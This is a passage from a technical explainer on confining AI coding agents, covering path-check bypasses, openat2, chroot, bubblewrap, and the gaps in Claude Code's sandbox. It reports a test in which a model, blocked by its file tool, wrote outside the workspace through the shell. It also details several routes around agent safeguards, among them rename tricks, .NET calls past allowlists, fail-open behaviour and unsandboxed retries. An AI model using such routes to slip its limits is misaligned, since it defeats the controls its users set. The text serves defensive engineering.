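Renaming defeats the check even when every path is written out in full. Suppose `plans/final.txt` is a protected path. Renaming `plans` to `drafts` changes the file's path to `drafts/final.txt`, which no rule covers, so the file can be edited and the directory renamed back. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found this fault in Claude Code. Users who allowed it to edit files also allowed it to run commands such as `mv` and `cp` within the workspace, and the usual restrictions on protected files did not fully apply to those commands. It blocked a plain move onto a protected file but missed the same move when the destination was given through an option or the path contained a variable or wildcard. The researchers also got a similar rename past some macOS sandbox profiles. Options can make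 permitted programs unsafe too, since some `git` commands that seem only to display information can also write files.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, shows how far a vendor can go with this approach and still fall short. At first, a bug made it use the older Windows shell every time, and it checked only how the line began. If `dir` was allowed, anything joined to it with `&&` was allowed too. After a fix, it used PowerShell's own parser to break a line into its parts, and compared each command it found with the allowlist. That handles `dir; date` correctly. But PowerShell is also a way into .NET, Microsoft's large programming library, and the parser doesn't class a call to a .NET function as a command. In this line, the check saw only `dir`:

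```
dir; [System.IO.File]::ReadAllText("C:\shop\list.txt")
```

A stricter check could refuse every line containing such a call, and later checks could refuse each new bypass the researchers find. But Commey observes that a general interpreter accepts any program as an argument, so no check on arguments can make it safe.

Models also switch to the shell when no attacker is involved. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, even in a mode that skips approval. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through its shell tool instead, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Claude Code's and Codex CLI's file tools did not block such writes in that test.

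### Opening a file relative to a directory

All these path checks pass the path back to the kernel as text and rely on it resolving to the same file they checked. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that such faults lie below the level of tool calls and should be stopped where the system resolves the path. Unix systems have had a way to do this for years.

When a program opens a directory, the descriptor it receives keeps referring to that directory even if somebody renames it or puts a link in its place. The call `openat` takes a directory descriptor and a relative path, and starts looking up the path from that directory. By itself, `openat` still follows links and `..`, so the lookup can lead outside that directory.

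A program can add the missing protection by opening the path one component at a time. For `notes/list.txt`, it opens `notes` relative to the workspace, then opens `list.txt` relative to the descriptor for `notes`, refusing links both times. If another process has already swapped `notes` for a link, the first open fails. A later swap has no effect because the program already holds the real directory open. Commey's system resolves the path before doing this, so links that stay inside the workspace still work. For reads, it also confirms that it has reached the inode it approved.

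Linux can do all of this in one call. Sarai, in *Securing Path Resolution*, a 2019 talk by the developer of `openat2`, goes through the partial defences in turn. A program can reject a link at the end of a path, and it can clean up links in the middle, but neither helps if somebody replaces a directory during the lookup. Sarai's solution was a set of options that restrict the lookup from beginning to end. In outline:

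```
workspace = open directory "/home/ana/shop"     # once, at the start

file = openat2(workspace, "notes/list.txt",
               resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH
                       + RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
```

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses the request if any step of the lookup leaves the given directory. It also rejects absolute paths and symbolic links to absolute paths, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. It allows `..` as long as the lookup stays inside the directory. If the kernel can't confirm this because directories are moving during the lookup, it returns an error and the program may try again.

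The other option blocks magic links, which are entries in the `/proc` directory that look like symbolic links but can lead straight to an object outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but the manual advises programmers to set this option explicitly in case that changes.

Both of Ana's earlier problems are now solved. When the model asks to create `assets/captions.txt`, the kernel finds the `assets` link and refuses, whether or not the file exists. When another process swaps `notes` for a link, the kernel either finds the link and refuses or has already opened the correct file. The kernel does the check and the use in the same lookup, so there is no interval between them.

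Models often write absolute paths, which the agent program must still convert into paths relative to the workspace. A mistake in the conversion can now produce a wrong file or an error, but the result can't be outside the workspace. A minor drawback is that the kernel refuses some harmless links. For example, it rejects a link in the workspace that contains `/home/ana/shop/notes` because the path is absolute, even though the destination is acceptable. The alternative, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, accepts absolute links but treats the workspace as the top of the file tree, so it would look for this one at `/home/ana/shop/home/ana/shop/notes`.

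`openat2` has been available since Linux 5.6, and FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent option. The standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it, which may explain why so few programs use it directly. Programs can use it through a library instead. Docs.rs' *pathrs 0.2.5* documents one by Sarai for Rust, C, Go and Python, which works only on Linux. By default, the path_jail library validates paths without holding descriptors, so it doesn't stop races, but it has an optional feature that uses the kernel on Linux 5.6 or later.

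Go has had a version in its standard library since release 1.24. A programmer opens the workspace with `os.OpenRoot` and then opens files through the resulting `Root` object:

```
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ana/shop")
f, err := root.Open("notes/list.txt")
```

On Unix systems, Neil explains, `Root` uses `openat` and related calls, and follows relative links that stay inside the directory. Coopersmith (2026), in *Go 1.26.2 and Go 1.25.9 are released with 10 security fixes*, passed on a notice about a race in `Root`'s function for changing file permissions. Linux silently ignored the option meant to stop that function from following links. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes another fault, from July. `Root` followed a link out of the directory if the link was the last name in a path that ended in a slash, as in `assets/`. Versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fix this fault.

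Two escapes in one year show that this code is hard to write. They are also a reason to put it in a shared library, where one fix reaches every program rebuilt with the new version. Most of the fifteen products in the Black Hat study, by contrast, needed separate reports and fixes.

Safe path checks are harder to write in JavaScript. Neil notes that the file functions of Node.js, the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser, don't include the `openat` family, and that Go's `Root` is open to races when it runs on top of those functions. Several of the faulty checks in the Black Hat slides call Node.js functions. Their programmers can fix the missing-file fallback in JavaScript, but to close the race they need a helper in another language or a sandbox that also covers the file tools.

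### Files that these calls still reach

A hard link gets past both `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `safe_join` because the lookup never leaves the workspace. Commey's system requires approval before it reads a file with more than one name, and does not start any program while the workspace contains such a file. This prevents the bypass but causes some false alarms, because Git creates hard links when it copies a repository on the same disk.

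A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at another place in the file tree. If that place is inside the workspace, the kernel treats the directory's contents as beneath the workspace, so `RESOLVE_BENEATH` lets the lookup continue. Another `openat2` option, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, blocks lookups that cross any mount. Go's `Root` allows such crossings, and according to comments in the source code of Go (2024), it also doesn't block special files in `/proc` or device files. Neil defends the choice by arguing that ordinary users can create links but need administrator rights to create a bind mount. That is reasonable on Ana's laptop, but if a container's owner has mounted extra directories under the workspace, the agent's file tools will be able to reach them.

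Protected paths also need separate handling. Ana's settings file is inside the workspace, so the kernel opens it under any of its names, and the agent program still has to recognise which file it has been given.

The largest gap is again that the protection doesn't cover the commands the agent runs, because `openat2` restricts only the call that requests the restriction. Commey's system therefore runs interpreters only inside a kernel sandbox. In a suite of 74 attacks that Commey assembled, 66 succeeded against a tool allowlist with simple path checks, and 56 succeeded after a typical sandbox was added around commands. Against the full system, which also confines the agent program itself, 2 succeeded. The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows.

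## From chroot to bubblewrap: giving a process its own file tree

`openat2` restricts one call at a time, and only in programs written to use it. An agent's commands include compilers, test suites and scripts that open files without it. To confine them, the kernel has to limit a whole process and everything it starts. One way is to give the process its own file tree, in which no path leads to the user's other files.

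### What chroot changes

The oldest Unix call of this kind is `chroot`. It changes a process's root directory, the starting point for absolute paths. If a process calls `chroot` on `/srv/box` and then asks for `/notes/list.txt`, the kernel opens `/srv/box/notes/list.txt`. The path `/../photos` doesn't lead outside that directory, because the kernel treats `/..` as `/`, which is now `/srv/box`. Programs that the process starts inherit the new root.

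According to Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call changes only the root directory used in path lookup. The process keeps its user ID and network access, and can still send signals to the user's other programs. It also keeps its open file descriptors and working directory, even if they are outside the new root. The manual describes the call as "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose".

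The weakness is in how the kernel handles `..`. A lookup stops climbing when it reaches the process's root directory, but if it started outside that directory, it never reaches it and can continue to the top of the real tree. This can happen when the program that started the process did not change the working directory, or left a descriptor open for an outside directory, which `openat` can use as a starting point. It can also happen if somebody moves a directory out of `/srv/box` while the process is working in it.

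`chroot` can't confine a process that is allowed to call it, such as one with administrator powers. The process can call `chroot` again and, because the call doesn't change its working directory, choose a new root that doesn't contain that directory.

Ordinary users can't call `chroot`, so Ana's agent program would need administrator rights just to set up this weak barrier. In *Sandlock*, a paper that presents a sandbox for agent commands, Wang and Zheng (2026) group `chroot` with ad-hoc controls that give weak guarantees.

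### Building a new tree and detaching the old one

Linux builds its file tree from *mounts*. Each mount attaches a filesystem, or part of one, at a directory. The main disk might be at `/` and a USB stick at `/media/usb`. A *mount namespace* is a separate list of mounts for a group of processes, so two processes in different namespaces can see different trees. Linux has several kinds of namespace. The Linux man page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as making a global resource look like a private copy to the processes inside it.

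A bind mount shows an existing directory at a second path without copying it, so changes made through either path affect the same files. The mount can also be read-only. That setting applies to the mount, not the files, so Ana can edit `list.txt` normally from outside the sandbox while a sandboxed command can only read it.

With these parts, a program can build a tree that contains only what a command needs. In outline:

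```
create a new mount namespace
make its mounts private
mount an empty temporary filesystem at /newroot
bind /usr             at /newroot/usr              (read-only)
bind /home/ana/shop   at /newroot/home/ana/shop
pivot_root            # /newroot becomes /, old tree moves to /oldroot
change directory to /
detach /oldroot
start the command
```

A new mount namespace begins with a copy of its creator's mount list, so the file tree looks the same at first. The second step is needed because most Linux systems mark their mounts as shared. According to the Linux man page *mount_namespaces(7)*, when something is mounted under a shared mount, the kernel repeats the new mount in every namespace that shares the existing one. Without the second step, a disk that Ana plugged in later could appear inside the sandbox.

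The program next fills the new tree and calls `pivot_root`. According to Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)*, this call makes the chosen mount the new root and moves the old root to a directory beneath it. The program then changes its working directory to the new root, because `pivot_root` does that only for processes that were at the old root itself. The process can still reach every old file through `/oldroot` until the program detaches the old tree.

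After `chroot`, the old tree remains attached above the process's root, so a process that gets past that root can reach it. With bubblewrap, the process's mount namespace no longer contains the old tree. A process that tried to escape with `chroot` and `..` would only reach the top of the new tree.

A request for `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg` now fails with "No such file or directory", the same error as for a misspelled name. A path check, by contrast, receives the name of a file that the process could open and has to identify it as one to refuse. The faults in the earlier sections came from that step. The new tree has no entry for `photos` under any spelling, so a link to it does not resolve. No path check is needed, so there is no interval between check and use. In the README of Bubblewrap, a program that builds such trees, the developer cgwalters similarly argues that lists of permitted paths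 are a bad idea because users can manipulate paths in many ways.

Two routes to outside files remain. Detaching a tree doesn't close open descriptors, so the program that starts the sandbox must not pass on a descriptor for an outside directory. And if a file in the workspace already has a hard link elsewhere, the command can open and change that file. The command can't create such a link itself, because Linux doesn't allow hard links from one mount to another, even on the same disk.

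### Administrator powers for an ordinary user

Changing mounts normally requires administrator privileges, which Linux divides into units called *capabilities*. `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` permits `chroot`, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` permits many operations, including mounting and `pivot_root`. Ana's processes have neither capability, but since Linux 3.8 an ordinary process can get both by creating a *user namespace*.

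A user namespace has its own user IDs and a table that maps them to IDs outside. Each line of the table contains three numbers. If Ana's user ID is 1000, this line gives her processes the administrator's ID, 0, inside the namespace:

```
0   1000   1
```

The first number is the start of a range of IDs inside the namespace, the second is the start of the matching range outside, and the third is the length of the range. According to the Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)*, an ordinary user may map only their own ID and may write the table only once. A sandbox can also map 1000 to 1000 so that Ana keeps her usual ID.

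The first process in the user namespace has every capability there but none in the namespace it came from. Each mount namespace belongs to a user namespace, and the kernel checks for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in that user namespace before allowing a mount. Ana's process can therefore create its own mount namespace and set up bind mounts, temporary filesystems and a new `/proc` in it. It still can't set the system clock, load a kernel module or mount a disk, because these operations require capabilities in the original user namespace.

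The mapping doesn't give access to other people's files. When a process opens a file, the kernel translates the process's IDs back to their original values before comparing them with the file's owner. A process with user ID 0 inside the namespace is therefore still treated as user 1000. It can't read the administrator's private files, but it can read everything Ana can, including her SSH key. The user namespace doesn't hide files by itself, but it gives the sandbox program the privileges to hide them.

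Since Linux 3.19, an ordinary user has to disable `setgroups`, the call that changes a process's groups, before mapping a group ID in a user namespace. Otherwise, the user could enter a namespace, drop membership of a group, and open files whose permission bits bar that group but admit everyone else.

A sandboxed command might also create a second user namespace, gain `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` there, and try to undo the sandbox's mounts. The kernel prevents this by locking mounts that it copies into a less privileged namespace. Suppose an administrator has hidden `/srv/plans/list.txt` by binding the empty device `/dev/null` on top of it. A process in the second namespace can bind another file on top, but it can't remove the `/dev/null` mount or make a read-only mount writable.

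Before ordinary users could create user namespaces, Bubblewrap got its privileges from the *setuid* bit, which makes a program run with the identity of its owner instead of the person who starts it. Debian installed Bubblewrap this way, with the administrator as owner, until January 2021, according to the package's change history (McVittie, 2026, *bubblewrap (0.12.0-1)*). A mistake in such a program can give an ordinary user control of the machine. The history lists two such faults in Bubblewrap, from 2020 and April 2026, though each required an unusual setup. Bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0*, from August 2026, drops the setuid mode because nearly all current distributions support unprivileged user namespaces. However, these namespaces let ordinary users reach kernel code that may contain bugs.

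### The no_new_privs flag

Setuid programs are also the reason Linux denies `chroot` to unprivileged processes. `sudo`, for example, is setuid and reads system files to determine who may act as administrator. If Ana could start it in a file tree she had arranged herself, it would read her versions of those files. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* gives this kind of substitution as the reason for the ban, which it calls an ad-hoc fix.

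The more general fix is `no_new_privs`, a flag that any process can set on itself. The process's children inherit the flag, and nobody can clear it. Once it is set, starting a program never gives the process a privilege it lacked. `sudo` still starts, but it runs as Ana and can't run commands as root. The flag doesn't remove privileges a process already has, and it doesn't stop a process from receiving an open descriptor from another program.

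Bubblewrap sets this flag in every sandbox. User namespaces provide some of the same protection, because the kernel ignores the setuid bit on a program whose owner has no ID in the namespace. The kernel also requires the flag before an ordinary user can install a seccomp filter. Otherwise, Ana could start a setuid program with some of its system calls blocked and make it misbehave.

### One bubblewrap command

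Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, puts these steps together. It starts with an empty tree on a temporary filesystem, adds what its options specify, detaches the old tree and starts the command. Suppose Ana's agent wants to run `make test`:

```
bwrap \
    --ro-bind / / \
    --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
    --tmpfs /tmp \
    --dev /dev \
    --proc /proc \
    --unshare-user \
    --unshare-pid \
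    --unshare-net \
    --new-session \
    --die-with-parent \
    --chdir /home/ana/shop \
    make test
```

Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* documents each option:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--ro-bind / /` | puts the whole existing file tree into the sandbox, read-only |
| `--bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop` | puts the workspace on top at its usual path, writable |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | provides an empty temporary directory that vanishes afterwards |
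| `--dev /dev` | provides a new set of basic devices such as `/dev/null` |
| `--proc /proc` | provides a new `/proc`, the directory in which the kernel lists processes |
| `--unshare-user` | creates a user namespace |
| `--unshare-pid` | creates a process namespace, so the command can't see or signal programs outside |
| `--unshare-net` | creates a network namespace with no connection to the outside |
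| `--new-session` | disconnects the command from Ana's terminal |
| `--die-with-parent` | kills everything in the sandbox if `bwrap` or the program that started it exits |
| `--chdir /home/ana/shop` | starts the command in the workspace |

`bwrap` applies the filesystem options in the order given. If the first two were swapped, the read-only tree would cover the writable workspace and every write would fail. Order also matters for `/proc`. The first option brings in the old `/proc`, which lists Ana's other programs and has magic links to their root directories, and the later option covers it with a new one. The sandbox needs a new `/dev` because ordinary bind mounts don't permit the use of device files.

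A sandboxed program connected to a terminal can insert characters as if the user had typed them, and Ana's shell would run them outside the sandbox. Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option prevents this but breaks interactive shells, so some programs that use bubblewrap instead block the system call that inserts the characters, using seccomp.

`--die-with-parent` also helps against check-to-use races, because nothing from `make test` is still running when the agent program makes its next file call.

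Bubblewrap needs no administrator rights, background service or disk image. Wang and Zheng put its start-up time at about 30 milliseconds, against 300 for Docker without administrator rights and 6 for Sandlock, their own tool. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so the difference from Docker is noticeable. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex CLI builds a very similar command on Linux, beginning with the same read-only bind of the whole disk.

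### What the command can still do

Suppose the build file runs four operations. The first writes to `notes/todo.txt` in the workspace. The kernel allows the write because the mount is writable and Ana owns the file, and the change remains after the sandbox exits.

The second tries to create `/home/ana/list.txt`. Ana's permission bits allow this, but the file would be on the read-only mount, so the kernel returns "Read-only file system". A wrongly expanded `$HOME` could still do damage, because a command that deleted the home directory would empty the workspace, though it would fail on everything outside it.

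The third operation reads Ana's private SSH key and succeeds. Making the disk read-only doesn't block reads, and the permission bits allow this one because the kernel treats the process as Ana when it compares owners.

The network namespace prevents the command from sending the key anywhere itself. But the agent program runs outside the sandbox and appends the command's output to the messages it sends to the model. If `make test` prints the key, the key leaves the machine that way. The command can also save a copy in the workspace, and Ana may later publish it with the rest of the project.

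The last operation follows `assets`, the link in the workspace to `/home/ana/photos`. The kernel resolves the link in the sandbox's tree, where the photo directory is on the read-only mount, so reading `assets/cat.jpg` works but creating `assets/captions.txt` fails. The faulty path checks described earlier approved this write, but the kernel blocks it because it resolves the link before checking whether the mount is read-only.

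Whether it is acceptable to let an agent read files outside its workspace depends on what else is on the disk. NVIDIA lists blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory but blocking reads as only recommended. That seems too lenient for a developer's laptop, where home directories are full of credentials and the agent could leak them through the connection it needs to reach its model.

### Hiding the home directory

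Ana can hide her other files by adding one option between the first two:

```
    --ro-bind / / \
    --tmpfs /home/ana \
    --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
```

An empty temporary directory now covers her home directory, and the workspace appears inside it. The results of the four operations change:

| Operation | Whole disk read-only | Home directory covered |
|---|---|---|
| write `notes/todo.txt` in the workspace | succeeds | succeeds |
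| create `/home/ana/list.txt` | fails, read-only | succeeds, but the file vanishes afterwards |
| read the private SSH key | succeeds | fails, no such file |
| read `assets/cat.jpg` through the link | succeeds | fails, no such file |

The drawback is that many tools keep their settings, and sometimes their own program files, in the home directory. The user has to find out which of these files a command needs and bind them back in.

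McCanna's *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access* goes further and starts with an empty file tree. Its command binds `/usr`, the system libraries, a few files from `/etc`, the project, and three items from the home directory. The SSH directory isn't bound, so it doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A credentials directory that a new tool creates later won't exist there either. If the sandbox instead exposed the whole disk read-only, the user would have to remember to hide that directory.

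McCanna also runs the whole agent inside `bwrap`, not just its commands. This puts the agent's file tools under the same limit, which closes the gap that let such tools follow links on behalf of a sandboxed command. But the agent needs the network to reach its model and its own login details, so any command it starts has access to both.

Secrets inside the project are harder to hide, because the sandboxed process needs access to the project's files. McCanna hides three files, `.env` and two variants, by binding `/dev/null` over each. The user must again list forbidden files by name, and an unlisted variant such as `.env.staging` would stay readable.

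### Sockets and mistakes in the set-up

Programs on the same machine often communicate through *sockets*, which can have path names in the file tree, like files. Neither a read-only mount nor a network namespace prevents a command from connecting to a socket that has a path name. Bubblewrap's README warns that anything mounted into the sandbox may offer a way out. It gives the example of the socket for D-Bus, a message service on Linux desktops, which a command could use to get the system's service manager to run something outside the sandbox. Binding the whole disk read-only can bring in that socket. An agent program that uses this layout has to mount something over such sockets or restrict their use with seccomp.

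The Bubblewrap README describes it as a tool for constructing sandboxes, not a finished sandbox, and says the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments". The kernel enforces whatever file tree `bwrap` builds, so if an agent program mistakenly binds `/home/ana` instead of `/home/ana/shop`, the kernel enforces the wider tree.

`bwrap` can also write outside the sandbox while setting it up. During set-up the old tree is still attached, and `bwrap` has to create directories and mount points in the new one. Suppose an agent program binds a cloned project into the sandbox and asks for a directory at `assets/cache` inside it. If an attacker had made `assets` a link that leads into the old tree, versions before 0.12.0 could follow it and create `cache` on the real disk. McVittie notes in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* (2026) that this happens before any sandboxed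 command starts, so a running command can't use it to escape. The new directory also belongs to the user who launched `bwrap`, who is normally not the administrator.

The fix uses `openat2` with `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` so that links can't lead out of the new tree during set-up. On older kernels, `bwrap` imitates this in its own code. Debian's new package omits that code, so it needs Linux 5.10 or later. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-87766*, the current stable release, trixie, received the fix in a security update, but the previous one, bookworm, remains vulnerable because the change was too extensive to backport to its older version of `bwrap`.

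## Claude Code's shell sandbox: what the operating system enforces and what it leaves out

Claude Code can run the model's shell commands inside bubblewrap on Linux or inside Seatbelt, the kernel's own sandbox, on macOS. Like other agent programs that use bubblewrap, it has to choose bubblewrap's arguments. Anthropic changes the details often, sometimes several times a week, so the behavior described below depends on the version.

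### Why Anthropic added it

When Claude Code launched, the model could read files freely, but the user had to approve writes, shell commands and network access. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented the sandbox as a remedy. The user sets the limits once, and commands then run inside them without prompting the user. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

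Neither figure measures safety. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a perfectly careful reviewer might also approve 93% of them. Showing that users are careless would also require a count of the harmful commands they approved.

The 84% is a reduction in interruptions, so a program that never asked anything would score 100%. With fewer prompts, people may plausibly read the remaining ones properly, but the figure doesn't measure that, or how many of the missing prompts users would have refused. A command that deletes everything in `notes` stays within the sandbox's limits, so it can run without a prompt even though Ana might have refused it.

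The reduction also depends on a second setting, which lets sandboxed commands skip the prompt. Turning on the sandbox used to allow this automatically, but since version 2.1.324, according to Anthropic's settings reference, the user has to choose it separately. Otherwise, sandboxed commands go through the usual permission checks.

### Seatbelt profiles

Seatbelt doesn't build a new file tree. It leaves the existing one in place and checks each operation against a list of rules called a profile. A program can pass a profile and a command to `sandbox-exec`, a tool included in macOS, and the kernel then applies the rules to that command and everything it starts. If Ana worked on a Mac, a much simplified profile for her project might be:

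```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny file-write* (literal "/Users/ana/shop/plans/final.txt"))
```

Each rule has a decision and an operation, and some also have a filter. `subpath` matches a directory and everything below it, while `literal` matches one path. When several rules match, the last one applies, so the final line protects a single file inside a writable directory. A real profile needs many more rules, because ordinary programs also use system services.

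The second line makes this profile *deny-by-default*, so the kernel refuses any operation that no rule allows. *kernex-sandbox 0.4.0*, the Docs.rs documentation for another agent sandbox, describes an *allow-by-default* profile, which permits everything except access to listed places. This approach breaks fewer programs but leaves open any sensitive directory the profile's author forgot to list. Claude Code uses deny-by-default for writes and allow-by-default for reads.

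Anthropic notes that Seatbelt compares its rules with the canonical path, so a rule for `/tmp/build` matches nothing on a Mac, where `/tmp` is a link. If the rule was meant to deny access, the files stay accessible and no error appears. Claude Code therefore also denies the real location when a denied path passes through a link. Checking the canonical path also blocks writes through the `assets` link in Ana's workspace, because the kernel applies the rules for her photo directory.

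Seatbelt checks a path when a command uses it, so a rule can cover a file that doesn't exist yet. Bubblewrap must set up its mounts before the command starts, and it needs an existing path to mount over. To deny writes to a missing file on Linux, Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder and removes it afterwards. If somebody kills the session first, the placeholder remains, and Claude Code may later be unable to save its own settings there. On Linux, permission to write in a directory that doesn't exist yet has no effect.

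### The default limits

A sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory, and any directories the user has added. It can read almost everything else on the disk, including the user's SSH key. Anthropic warns that there is no built-in list of credential files, so Claude Code protects only those the user names. It also treats some configuration files inside the workspace as protected paths.

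Ana can hide her home directory from sandboxed commands while keeping the project readable:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

This works only in the project's own settings file, where `.` means the project. In Ana's personal settings file, `.` means `~/.claude`, so her commands could no longer read the project.

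Sandboxed commands reach the network through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on their behalf. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection of its own. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. If the domain isn't on the list, Claude Code usually asks the user for approval. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate model that reviews actions, reviews the request instead. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the proxy allows the connection unless the user has set a strict allowlist.

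By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one. Even when the name is accurate, allowing a host can permit more than the user intended. If Ana allows `github.com` so that her tools can download code, a command may be able to upload her files there too.

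The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a command could read Ana's SSH key and send it to a stranger. If only the network were limited, a command could add a line to her shell's start-up file, and the next terminal she opened would run that line with full network access. By default, commands can read nearly everything, so keeping secrets on the machine depends mostly on the network limit.

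The sandbox's network limit has failed at least once. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a fault in the open-source package on which Claude Code builds its sandbox. An empty list of allowed domains should have blocked all network access, but the package did not properly enforce it, and sandboxed code could still make requests. Version 0.0.16 fixed the fault.

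Claude Code offers *masking* for commands that need a credential. On Linux, the command reads a copy of the credential file containing a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts, which requires it to decrypt the traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead. A user can supply a pattern that picks out the secret within a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux lets the command read the real file by default.

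### Programs that stay outside

The sandbox is off by default and can be turned on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. Once on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own file tools follow permission rules instead. If a user adds their SSH directory to `denyRead`, `cat` can no longer open the keys there, but the Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the directory is better because Claude Code applies it to the file tools and also copies it into the sandbox's policy.

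On 30 October 2026, Claude Code's file tools gained a setting, `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that makes them refuse writes outside the working directories in every permission mode (Anthropic, 2026). *Ring-0 by Default* reported that the tools wrote outside the workspace. The setting addresses that behaviour, but it is still a path check in the agent program, so the limit is advisory.

Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. If Ana installs the MCP filesystem server, its `validatePath` function is again the only check that keeps the model out of her other files. Hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session, have the same access. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks through code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a cloned project contained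 a settings file with a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook before asking whether to trust the project. The shell sandbox would not have confined the hook. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads such settings.

A newer exception is the *mod*, a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code. Any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox. Since 9 November 2026, mods written by the model turn on without a confirmation prompt in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permissions. This happens even if an organisation's settings forbid unsandboxed commands, so the ban does not cover everything the model can run.

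To sandbox all of these programs together, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox package. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. Even when the whole process is sandboxed, Claude Code needs to write to its configuration directory. Unless the user denies writes to the right files there, a session could leave a hook that runs without the sandbox at the next launch.

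### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox *fails open* by default, meaning that commands still run when the sandbox is unavailable. On Linux, the sandbox needs bubblewrap and a small network relay called socat. If either is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. A developer who enables the sandbox on a laptop and copies the settings to a new server may therefore have no sandbox there.

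Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit with an error instead. If the initial check succeeds but the sandbox then fails to initialise, the session continues and Claude Code blocks each command meant for the sandbox.

On some systems, bubblewrap needs extra configuration after installation. The default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops it from creating user namespaces until an administrator adds an exception. In an unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't mount a new `/proc`, so commands fail. A weaker mode reuses the container's `/proc`, which exposes information about other processes. Anthropic recommends this mode only where the container already provides enough isolation.

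Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Commands run with the user's normal access, or, if `failIfUnavailable` is on, Claude Code doesn't start. An early version of Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, said that native support was planned, and Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* mentions an alpha Windows version of the standalone package. For now, Windows users who want sandboxing have to run Claude Code in a container or in WSL2, which provides a Linux system inside Windows.

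On WSL2, a sandboxed Linux command can launch a Windows program such as `cmd.exe`, which then runs outside the sandbox. The launch request travels through a Unix socket, which Claude Code can block only if an optional seccomp filter is present. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an older version of the current guide, said that sandboxed commands could not launch Windows programs, but the current guide says this depends on the filter.

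Ana can check her own set-up by asking Claude to create a file in her home directory and declining any offer to retry outside the sandbox. Claude has to run the command itself, because commands she types into Claude Code after an exclamation mark usually run outside the sandbox and so wouldn't test it.

### Retrying a blocked command

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. In an interactive terminal session, the decision depends mainly on the permission mode:

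| Permission mode | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept edits | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | a classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | the command runs without a prompt |

Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode as the new default, though users who had chosen another mode could keep their setting. A model therefore now often decides whether a retry is allowed. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they execute, so some still get through, though this figure isn't specific to retries.

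An existing permission rule can let a command run outside the sandbox without a new decision from the user. Suppose Ana allows every `make` command because she got tired of approving tests. If `make test` fails in the sandbox, the same rule approves a retry outside it, and whatever the model has put in the build file runs with her full access.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` makes Claude Code ignore the parameter. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could override a `false` in the user's personal settings and turn retries outside the sandbox back on.

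### Excluded commands

Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox, such as `docker compose *`. These commands have no file restrictions and don't pass through the proxy, although the normal permission rules still apply. Anthropic's settings reference calls excluding commands "a convenience, not a security boundary".

Claude Code matches the list against the text of the command line. This has the usual problems of text matching, but when in doubt, Claude Code keeps the line in the sandbox. A line runs outside the sandbox only if every command on it matches an entry, and a `cd`, a redirection to a file or a command substitution keeps the whole line inside. The flawed allowlists in the Black Hat findings instead approved lines they had not fully parsed.

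A command's text doesn't show what an excluded program will do. For example, `docker compose` follows instructions in a file that is usually in the workspace. The model can edit that file with a permitted write, then run the excluded command, which carries out the new instructions with the user's access. A project's settings file can also add exclusions. Claude Code ignores the project's exclusions if an administrator has disabled retries through managed settings, which an organisation deploys, or if the user has disabled them with a command-line flag. Disabling retries in the user's personal settings file doesn't make Claude Code ignore the project's exclusions.

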